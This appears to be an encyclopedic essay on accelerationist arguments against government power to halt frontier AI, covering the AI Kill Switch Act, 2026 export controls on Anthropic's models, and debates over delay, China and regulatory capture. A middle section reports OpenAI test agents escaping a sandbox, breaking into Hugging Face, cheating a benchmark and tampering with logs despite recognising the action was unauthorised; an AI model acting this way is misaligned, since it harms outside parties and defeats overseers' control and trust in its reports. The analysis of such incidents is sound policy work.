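# Accelerationists and venture capitalists on government power to stop AI development

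## The people, the texts and the powers in dispute

In the politics of artificial intelligence (AI), accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as they can and oppose government limits on that work. Since 2023 they have argued, first in essays and on social media and later through lobbying, that governments should not pause or halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Their opponents are safety advocates, the researchers, campaigners and lawmakers who want binding limits on frontier AI because they fear catastrophic harm from it. Much of the dispute is about halt authority, a government's legal power, established before any emergency, to order a developer to stop training, releasing or running a model. The dispute is mainly in the United States because most of the leading developers are there.

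### Andreessen, Verdon and the essays of 2023

Marc Andreessen co-wrote the early web browser Mosaic and co-founded Netscape. In 2009, he and Ben Horowitz set up the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. A venture firm buys stakes in young companies with its investors' money and keeps a share of the profit if the stakes gain value. In 2023, a16z led funding rounds for the chatbot company Character.AI and the French model developer Mistral, and it has also invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. A law that delayed those companies' models, or took them off the market, would cost the firm money. The firm is also a main backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns on AI policy.

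Guillaume Verdon is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum machine learning at Google. In May 2022, under the name "Beff Jezos", he and three other pseudonymous authors published the newsletter from which effective accelerationism (e/acc) grew, an online movement that treats faster technological growth as a moral aim. Its founders argue from thermodynamics that life is a way of capturing and using energy, and that civilisation ought to use ever more of it. Adherents mostly consider the risk of extinction from AI negligible, and trust competition among many AI systems to contain it better than a regulator could. Verdon also has a commercial interest in the dispute. He co-founded Extropic, a start-up that designs chips for AI and raised $14.1 million in seed money in 2023, and a long pause in AI development would reduce demand for such chips. That interest is a reason to check his factual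 claims, though it doesn't refute his arguments.

Andreessen's two essays came out of an argument others had started. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, added that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No major laboratory announced a pause in response. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. At the end of the month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and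 nuclear war.

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* a week later, on 6 June, and treated the alarm as a moral panic. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed on 16 October. No single event prompted the manifesto, which attacks pessimism about technology in general and treats AI as one case among several. Its closing list of "patron saints" includes Verdon's pseudonym.

### Five ways to stop or slow a model

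The open letter already conflated a voluntary pause by companies with a government-imposed moratorium, and people on both sides have since added other things to the confusion.

A voluntary pause depends on the developers' consent. The industry came closest to one in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on it to slow, though not stop, the improvement of its models. Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Amodei also wanted regulation to cover every US frontier developer so that none would lose ground by slowing down. He had reason to ask for it, because a company that agrees voluntarily can later change its mind, and no official can hold it to its word.

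Requiring a licence before training reverses the default, because the developer may not begin until an official agrees. By contrast, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements for developing or distributing models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed something nearer to a licence, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make government testing compulsory for developers above a computing threshold. But according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill's check would come before a model is marketed, not before it is trained.

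An order to stop training can apply to a model that nobody outside the company has seen. The moratorium in the 2023 letter would have needed such orders. It seems the temporary pause on advanced AI development in a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would have needed them too. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) cite the bill as a sign of lawmakers' alarm.

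An order to withdraw a released model comes much later. It ends customers' access, but the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the working model) and may continue training a successor. Such an order also has little effect on a model whose weights the public has already downloaded.

Last, a legislature can require a company to build a mechanism for shutting its model down. This requirement does not by itself give anyone the power to order a shutdown.

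Powers to license, to stop training and to withdraw a model all count as halt authority if the law grants them before the crisis in which officials want to use them. A voluntary pause does not count, because the government has nothing to enforce. A law that only requires developers to build a shutdown switch does not count either, because it makes a future order easier to carry out but does not authorise one. It is harder to classify a case in which an official hurriedly stops a model under an old statute written for other purposes, because the courts would then have to decide whether the statute already gave the official that authority.

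### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act has one sponsor from each party in the House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu of California and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, soon after an autonomous agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would require AI developers to build a shutdown mechanism and let the government order its use.

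Under the sponsors' text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others, for example through a hosted service or a programming interface, and if it and its affiliates took in at least $500 million in AI revenue in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. A laboratory that trains a very capable model but sells nothing would therefore not be covered, nor would a newcomer in its first year of sales. The thresholds could change, because the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after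 that.

Companies covered by the law would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

A covered incident is the trigger for an emergency order as well. The term takes in four kinds of event:

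- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

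The Secretary must determine that an incident has already occurred, so a forecast of danger is not enough. Events during red-teaming, the adversarial testing of a model, or other structured testing do not count. It is therefore doubtful that the bill would cover the incident that prompted it, the Hugging Face breach, which began inside an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). One could argue that the exclusion stops applying once an agent breaks out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The requirement that a company offer the system to third parties would still be an obstacle.

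The Secretary gives the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the measures must be proportionate to the incident. The measures the bill lists are the same ones companies must be technically able to carry out, and all of them concern running a model or giving access to it. Training is not listed, although the words "may include" leave some room to argue that an order could cover it. The company must preserve the model's weights, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The agency then verifies compliance, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

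No judge has to approve an order beforehand, and a company can seek review only after it is issued. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company may also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders. Fines can reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions.

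H.R. 9917 is not law. In late November 2026 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. The bill would let the federal government halt models in commercial use, but would give it at most a contestable claim to the power to halt training.

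### The restrictions of June 2026

By then, the executive branch had stopped two released models without any such statute. Trump's order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company then needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic traced the letter to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and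 could make it identify security flaws in software.

On paper, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on foreign access and did not order a withdrawal. But the requirement took effect at once, and Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everybody. Its other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce did not forbid the company to train new models.

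The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly. This letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on exports for military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia.

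Both grounds are open to attack. The letter applied to every foreign national, but the regulation concerns particular countries. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, raises a more basic doubt. A user who sends a prompt and receives a reply never sees the model's weights or source code, so it is hard to say what the company has exported. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the same bureau of the Commerce Department did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. The government would most likely answer that access gradually leaks the technology through distillation, in which a rival laboratory asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged the directive in federal court on 23 June. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the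 export-control bureau later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The Kill Switch Act would require consultation with Commerce and the intelligence director.

Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick left open reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company fell short.

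OpenAI's case involved no published order. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributed this limit to a government request and said the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of about 20 companies. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, after further testing by a Commerce Department centre. A White House official denied that the administration had given clearance, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest with the companies. Yet unnamed sources in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* said Lutnick had phoned Altman to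 warn him against a public release without approval. OpenAI's delay was formally voluntary, but it came two weeks after Commerce had driven a competitor's best models off the market.

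## The argument that stopping AI does more harm than AI will

Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks in June 2026. Andreessen objects to much longer delays. He argues that a halt would kill people whom AI could have saved, that nobody has shown AI to be dangerous in the way safety advocates fear, and that China would overtake any country that stopped. Verdon adds that the growth of intelligence follows from physics, so people should help it along.

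### Lives lost to delay

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen writes that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths. He calls the deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder", in a passage that 404 Media quotes. Murder is the wrong word because it implies an intention to kill, but a regulator who delays a working treatment does bear some responsibility for the patients who die waiting. Those patients are easy to overlook because nobody can name them.

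Suppose AI would save 1 million lives a year and a government stops it for one year. The halt would lead to 1 million deaths, roughly 0.012 per cent of the 8.2 billion people alive. If it also lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.012 percentage points, say from 5 per cent to 4.988 per cent, it saves as many lives in expectation as are lost. If AI would save 10 million lives a year, the chance would have to fall by about 0.12 points for the halt to save as many lives as are lost. Even if AI could prevent every death on Earth, about 62 million a year at 170,000 a day, a fall of roughly 0.76 points would be enough.

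The calculation assumes that a halt lowers the risk. It might not if other companies or countries carry on, and then the million people would die without any reduction in risk. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10 per cent, and suggests that progress could even speed up as its staff and computing power moved to rivals. The post favours a coordinated slowdown for that reason.

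The sum also assumes that all of AI's benefits stop for the year, which overstates what most proposals would stop. An order to stop training frontier models would still let hospitals use the models they have. Fortune (2023) asked in reply to the manifesto whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. On the other hand, if AI would have saved more lives each year than the year before, the total loss from a one-year delay eventually equals the larger number saved in a later year. The sum also counts all deaths equally and leaves out people not yet born. Including them would make extinction far worse.

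Nobody knows either of the main inputs to this arithmetic, but it does show that Andreessen can't win the argument by pointing to the harm from delay alone, because a very small reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh it. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, a reply on the blog Pixel Envy, makes the related complaint that Andreessen calls deaths from a lack of AI murder but doesn't use the word for deaths from a lack of oversight.

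The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made his name partly by warning about human extinction, has published a more careful version of the case against delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, then raises life expectancy if

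(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

That compares launching now with never launching. When waiting is possible and safety research lowers the risk in the meantime, the best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

where p₀ is the risk today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Take a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The formula gives a delay of about eight months. With a starting risk of 50 per cent it gives a little over nine years, and with 5 per cent it gives none.

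These figures probably understate the best delay. A death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but the 170,000 daily deaths Bostrom cites are only about 0.76 per cent of the population a year. The formula therefore makes the first years of waiting look about three times as deadly as they are. The model also treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, and hardly anyone would accept those deaths for the benefit of the other 3 per cent.

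In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that Bostrom left out future generations, the preferences people actually have (most would refuse a large risk of dying soon in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000) and consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom had already acknowledged leaving out future generations, and he notes that his own work from 2003 showed that very long delays could be best once future people count. When he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he also advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

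Even if its assumptions are right, Bostrom's paper only partly supports accelerationists. He expects safety research to go fastest once a dangerous system exists and researchers can study it, so in a more detailed version of the model the best plan is often to develop quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. A government might need the authority to order a halt to bring about that late pause. However, Bostrom is wary of government moratoriums and lists ways they could backfire. An early pause that looks pointless could discredit a later one, an exemption for national security could move the work into the military, and chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends.

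### Whether anyone has shown the danger

All of this matters only if there is a real chance that AI will kill people on a large scale. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, that it did not evolve to fight for survival as animals did, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also considers the fear unscientific, and asks its proponents for a testable hypothesis, a result that would falsify it, and a way to know when development is entering a danger zone.

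Andreessen's essay is inconsistent about what AI lacks. In marginal notes on a copy of it, the scholar Alan Jacobs remarks that Andreessen promises infinitely patient and compassionate AI tutors early on but later insists that AI is only code. Jacobs also finds the extinction scenario implausible, so he has no stake in defending it.

Safety advocates reply that a machine can do harm without being alive or wanting anything. A system has a goal if it selects actions by how well they bring about some result, as a chess program does when it takes an opponent's queen to reach checkmate. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, which Häggström traces to early work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro and Bostrom, systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources, access and freedom from interruption. Such systems could harm people who are in the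 way.

In 2023 Andreessen could dismiss this as speculation, but a July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gave both sides an actual case to examine. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them with reduced safeguards in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks got around the isolation, exchanged information on an improvised message board and looked for answers on other companies' systems, which led them to break into Hugging Face.

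The research institute METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated independently and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. These efforts were useless because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

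Nobody told the agents to do this. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised, but carried on. OpenAI's staff did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had by then reported the attack to the police without knowing whose models were behind it.

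This counters the category error argument, because the agents were not alive and still pursued a goal by means that their developer had not intended and did not notice for days. It is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's assurance that people control AI. It doesn't show that AI will try to kill anyone, since the agents were pursuing a test score. Booth describes the immediate consequences as limited, though he adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

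A less alarming interpretation is that OpenAI was at fault. A security specialist quoted in Lawfare strongly suspected a control failure in the company's testing laboratory. OpenAI's technical report partly supports this, because the company concluded that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. But safety advocates expect developers to make mistakes with containment, and have never claimed that a well-contained model would escape. A mistake by OpenAI, one of the best-resourced developers in the world, would fit that expectation.

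The incident also partly meets the demand for a test. The theory predicts that capable agents under pressure to complete a task will sometimes seek access nobody gave them and evade controls, and researchers can count how often they do. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more cases of agents violating their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies. If such behaviour became rarer as models grew more capable, without developers training specifically against it, that would count against the fear. People could not safely test the final step, from agents that cheat and break in to agents that wipe out humanity.

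Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, asks for proof of "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines and ordinary software. In a conversation that a16z published as *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), he and his fellow partner Anjney Midha discussed why policymakers had, in their view, wrongly equated open-source AI with nuclear risk. Marginal risk is a sensible standard for misuse, because withdrawing a chatbot protects nobody if the instructions it repeats are in any library.

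It works less well for the behaviour at OpenAI, because a search engine doesn't break into a company by itself. Some people in the security field think that an open-weight model from 2025, given suitable software, could have broken out in a similar way. If they are right, the newest models added little marginal risk in July, but only because the public had already downloaded models that were just as dangerous in this respect, and a halt order can't reach those copies. A second problem is that waiting for evidence is reasonable only for harms that people can survive and repair, since conclusive evidence of any other harm arrives too late to use. Casado could fairly answer that this reasoning would justify banning almost anything that someone can imagine going wrong.

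### The race with China

Andreessen does see a danger in Chinese dominance of AI, which he calls "the single greatest risk of AI" in the 2023 essay. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control populations and intends to spread that use abroad through its 5G networks, its Belt and Road loans and consumer apps such as TikTok. He wants American companies, scientists and government to pursue together the strategy he attributes to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War, "We win, they lose". On this view, a US pause would be close to surrender, since Chinese laboratories would keep working.

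By 2026 a16z had shifted its emphasis towards open models. The firm's summary of *Marc Andreessen: Who Runs the World's AI?* (2026) says that he discussed what is at stake if America loses the race and why open source complicates the competition. In April a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026) argued that Chinese developers had taken the lead in open-source AI because the Biden administration preferred closed models, and warned that the values in Chinese models' weights would shape how devices everywhere interpret subjects such as Tiananmen Square. In Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), *Beyond P(doom)*, a June conversation with Navin Girishankar of the think tank CSIS, Andreessen said that many of the largest barriers to American progress were institutional and arose from regulation, policy choices and infrastructure. Competition with China thus became a reason to remove many kinds of domestic rules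 as well as to reject a pause.

How far a halt would set the United States back depends on its length. The strongest public models in late 2026 are American, and the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind. The United States could therefore stop for a few weeks and still be ahead, but a year's halt on training would probably use up the lead. Bostrom similarly argues that a leading company can use its lead to take extra precautions, and that the pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up. An order that withdraws one released model but lets training continue, as Commerce's restrictions on Anthropic did, reduces the lead even less.

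A lead is also worth little if the other side can steal it. Andreessen made this point himself in March 2024, when he described OpenAI as a tempting target for Chinese espionage (Hetzner, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*). If he was right, racing ahead without better security would partly have meant supplying China with the technology. Senator Mark Warner takes a middle position, saying that America needs to win the race but that "pedal to the metal and no guardrails at all" is the wrong model for doing so (quoted in *AI #179 Part 2*).

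Safety advocates need China to join any longer pause. Bostrom sketches how this might work if the two countries were level as dangerous systems approached. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors might verify that the biggest AI centres stood idle. He also notes that each side would be tempted to cheat, and covert projects might continue while the honest party waited. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an inspector watching idle chips would miss progress in algorithms.

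Beijing's stated position is more favourable to an agreement than Andreessen suggests in his essay. In November 2023, China joined the United States and other governments in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither step commits China to stop training any AI system, and a government that is behind has an obvious interest in the leader slowing down. These statements therefore justify testing Beijing's position in negotiations, but they are a poor reason to stop first and hope that China follows.

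The China argument depends heavily on the previous dispute, because who builds AI first matters enormously if the builder keeps control of it. If developers are likely to lose control, building it first does not protect Americans, and both governments have a selfish reason to agree.

### Verdon's argument from physics

Verdon's case doesn't depend on China or on medicine. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an early statement of effective accelerationism, starts from dissipative adaptation, an idea associated with the physicist Jeremy England. When an outside source drives energy through a collection of matter, the matter can settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat. The argument then runs as follows:

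1. The universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy, roughly speaking disorder.
2. Living things do this well, and copies of them do more of it, so life replicates and evolution follows.
3. Intelligence is the same process on a shorter timescale, because it lets an organism recognise patterns that lead to resources.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many agents. Capitalism moves resources to the useful ones, which makes it a form of intelligence too.
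5. Adaptation needs variety. Regulators suppress variety, and they can't predict a chaotic system well enough to steer it.
6. People should therefore speed the process up and follow what the notes call the "will of the universe", even if intelligence eventually leaves biological bodies behind.

The physics behind the first step is real, but it is narrower than the use Verdon makes of it. The notes cite work by Jarzynski and Crooks on systems away from equilibrium. Crooks's theorem compares the probability of a process with that of the same process running backwards:

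P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k),

where ΔS is the entropy produced and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is thus very unlikely to undo itself. This doesn't mean that, of two different futures, the one with more entropy is the likelier. England's own comparison of two outcomes also depends on how easily the system can reach each of them, and a high barrier can outweigh the dissipation.

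Thermodynamics also does not determine how fast anything happens. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature and pressure, but it turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. Paper can release energy by burning in air, but it can sit in a library for centuries until someone sets it alight. A law that delayed AI by one year or fifty would be as compatible with physics as a law that subsidised it.

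The larger gap is between the fifth step and the sixth. Even a correct account of where matter tends to go would not be a reason to help it get there. One reader made this objection under the notes with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body's nutrients return to the ecosystem. Followers of Verdon can reply that they value civilisation, and that the notes describe turning energy into "utility" as well as entropy. But a forest fire also dissipates energy very quickly. Deciding that civilisation produces "utility" and a fire doesn't is a value judgement that physics doesn't supply.

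Accelerationists could fall back on the prediction that societies which accelerate will outcompete those which don't. The notes support this with Fisher's theorem in population genetics, which links how fast natural selection raises average fitness to how much fitness varies. Such selection works by letting failures die out while others survive. That is a reasonable way to find a good phone or business model, and it is an argument against heavy regulation of most products. But it does not help with an error that would destroy every competitor at once, which is the kind safety advocates want a halt to prevent.

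Verdon's premises also fit badly with Andreessen's. The notes describe consciousness as something that intelligence reaches at sufficient scale, and present non-biological minds as a good thing. Andreessen tells his readers not to worry because AI will no more come alive than a toaster will. Both men oppose a halt, but it is hard to accept both Verdon's forecast and Andreessen's main reason for feeling safe.

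## The argument that a power to stop AI would be captured or abused

Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might still not trust a government with the power to stop it. Andreessen argues that big companies could turn that power against smaller competitors, a form of regulatory capture, and that officials could use it to control what the public does and says.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described the alliance behind American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained customers when the shops were closed. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen sets the story in 1920s Prohibition and applies it to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from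 start-ups and open-source competitors. He also counts many paid AI safety researchers as bootleggers. He argues that the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive.

A rule can favour large companies without any conspiracy, because much of the cost of obeying it is the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose a licensing law costs every developer $10 million a year. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would lose half of it. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion, so Anthropic would lose about 0.015 per cent.

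Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He writes that reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but that the big banks took over the law and are now "much, much larger". *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), published by his firm, a16z, also uses this example and adds that more than a thousand small community banks have closed since the Act.

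The big banks Andreessen has in mind did grow, but as a group they grew more slowly than the rest of their industry. According to their annual reports, the combined assets of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo rose 46 per cent, from about $7.6 trillion at the end of 2010 to $11.0 trillion at the end of 2022. Over those years, the assets of all federally insured banks grew by about 77 per cent and the US economy by more than 70 per cent in current dollars. Of the four, only JPMorgan roughly kept pace with the economy.

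The closures are weak evidence as well, since the number of US banks had already fallen from about 18,000 in the mid-1980s to about 8,500 in 2007. The near disappearance of new banks after 2010 fits Andreessen's theory better, and regulation may have contributed to it. However, the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014) that at least three quarters of the drop in new banks would have happened without regulatory changes, mainly because interest rates were low and the economy was weak.

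Companies can also capture regulation by getting it loosened. In 2018, after lobbying by Silicon Valley Bank and others, Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest federal supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, three months before Andreessen published his essay.

### When the industry asks for brakes

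Andreessen's theory would be impossible to test if all corporate support for regulation counted as bootlegging, so it's more useful to ask who would bear the burden of the rule a company supports. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train, is an example. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which the bill would have covered, opposed it or raised serious objections, while Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Most of these incumbents didn't want the bill, which counts against the idea that it favored them. McCune objects that some versions would have burdened research laboratories and hobbyists just as heavily.

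Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, recounts a more ambitious request from the incumbents' own employees. In July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted the option to slow down in case the technology advanced too fast for the people building it to keep up, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

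A limit on the most advanced models holds the leaders back while others catch up. That is roughly the opposite of a rule that keeps newcomers out, which a "bootlegger" (someone who backs regulation for profit) would want. But the letter didn't define the tools, so officials could write either kind of rule under it.

Amodei's September essay was more specific. According to Parekh's summary, Anthropic would start by giving outside safety evaluators desks, company laptops and access to its training processes, with the right to publish what they found. Regulation covering all US frontier developers would come next. Amodei prefers checkpoints based on a model's capabilities to limits on computing power, which he considers easier to game. For example, a model able to defeat common sandboxing would need certified alignment properties (evidence that it does what its developer intends) before it could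 be released. Agreements with China would come last, ranging from a ban on AI for bioweapons, which he thinks feasible, to a full pause, which he thinks unlikely any time soon.

Parts of this plan should worry anyone who finds Andreessen's theory plausible. In a footnote, Amodei asks for an antitrust waiver, which would let competitors agree on how fast to improve their products. Competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements, and a company could use an agreement like this to protect its lead. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as the precedent for embedded evaluators. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim of Columbia University to examine its supervision, and he reported in 2009 that its examiners deferred too much to the banks. Evaluators who work in a developer's offices for years could also become too deferential, although their right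 to publish would make it easier for outsiders to notice.

David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser to Trump, was the main accuser in 2026. Kahn reports that in August Sacks repeated his charge that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily meet. Sacks wrote that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices known for their queues, and that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting developers below a certain revenue or training cost.

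An exemption of this kind largely answers the objection. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts companies with less than $500 million in AI revenue, so a $10 million compliance cost would take at most 2 per cent of a covered company's AI revenue. But an official would revise the thresholds every year, which gives companies an annual occasion to lobby. Kahn's reply to Sacks, that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, is less convincing. Opening a restaurant costs much less than training a frontier model, so many restaurants can survive rules that might deter the few companies that could enter frontier AI.

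Anthropic's experience in June also fits the theory badly. Amodei had just published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Newcomer's *Anthropic’s Pro-Regulation Message Is Good Marketing Because It’s Sincere* describes the company as asking governments to regulate models at least as seriously as cars, aircraft and drugs. Within days, the Commerce Department's export controls took Anthropic's best models off the market. A company that asks for the government to have the power to halt AI can't be sure of controlling that power. But the episode also points to a kind of capture that Andreessen does not discuss. The government acted after a report from Amazon's researchers, and any company with a security team could produce a similar report about a rival.

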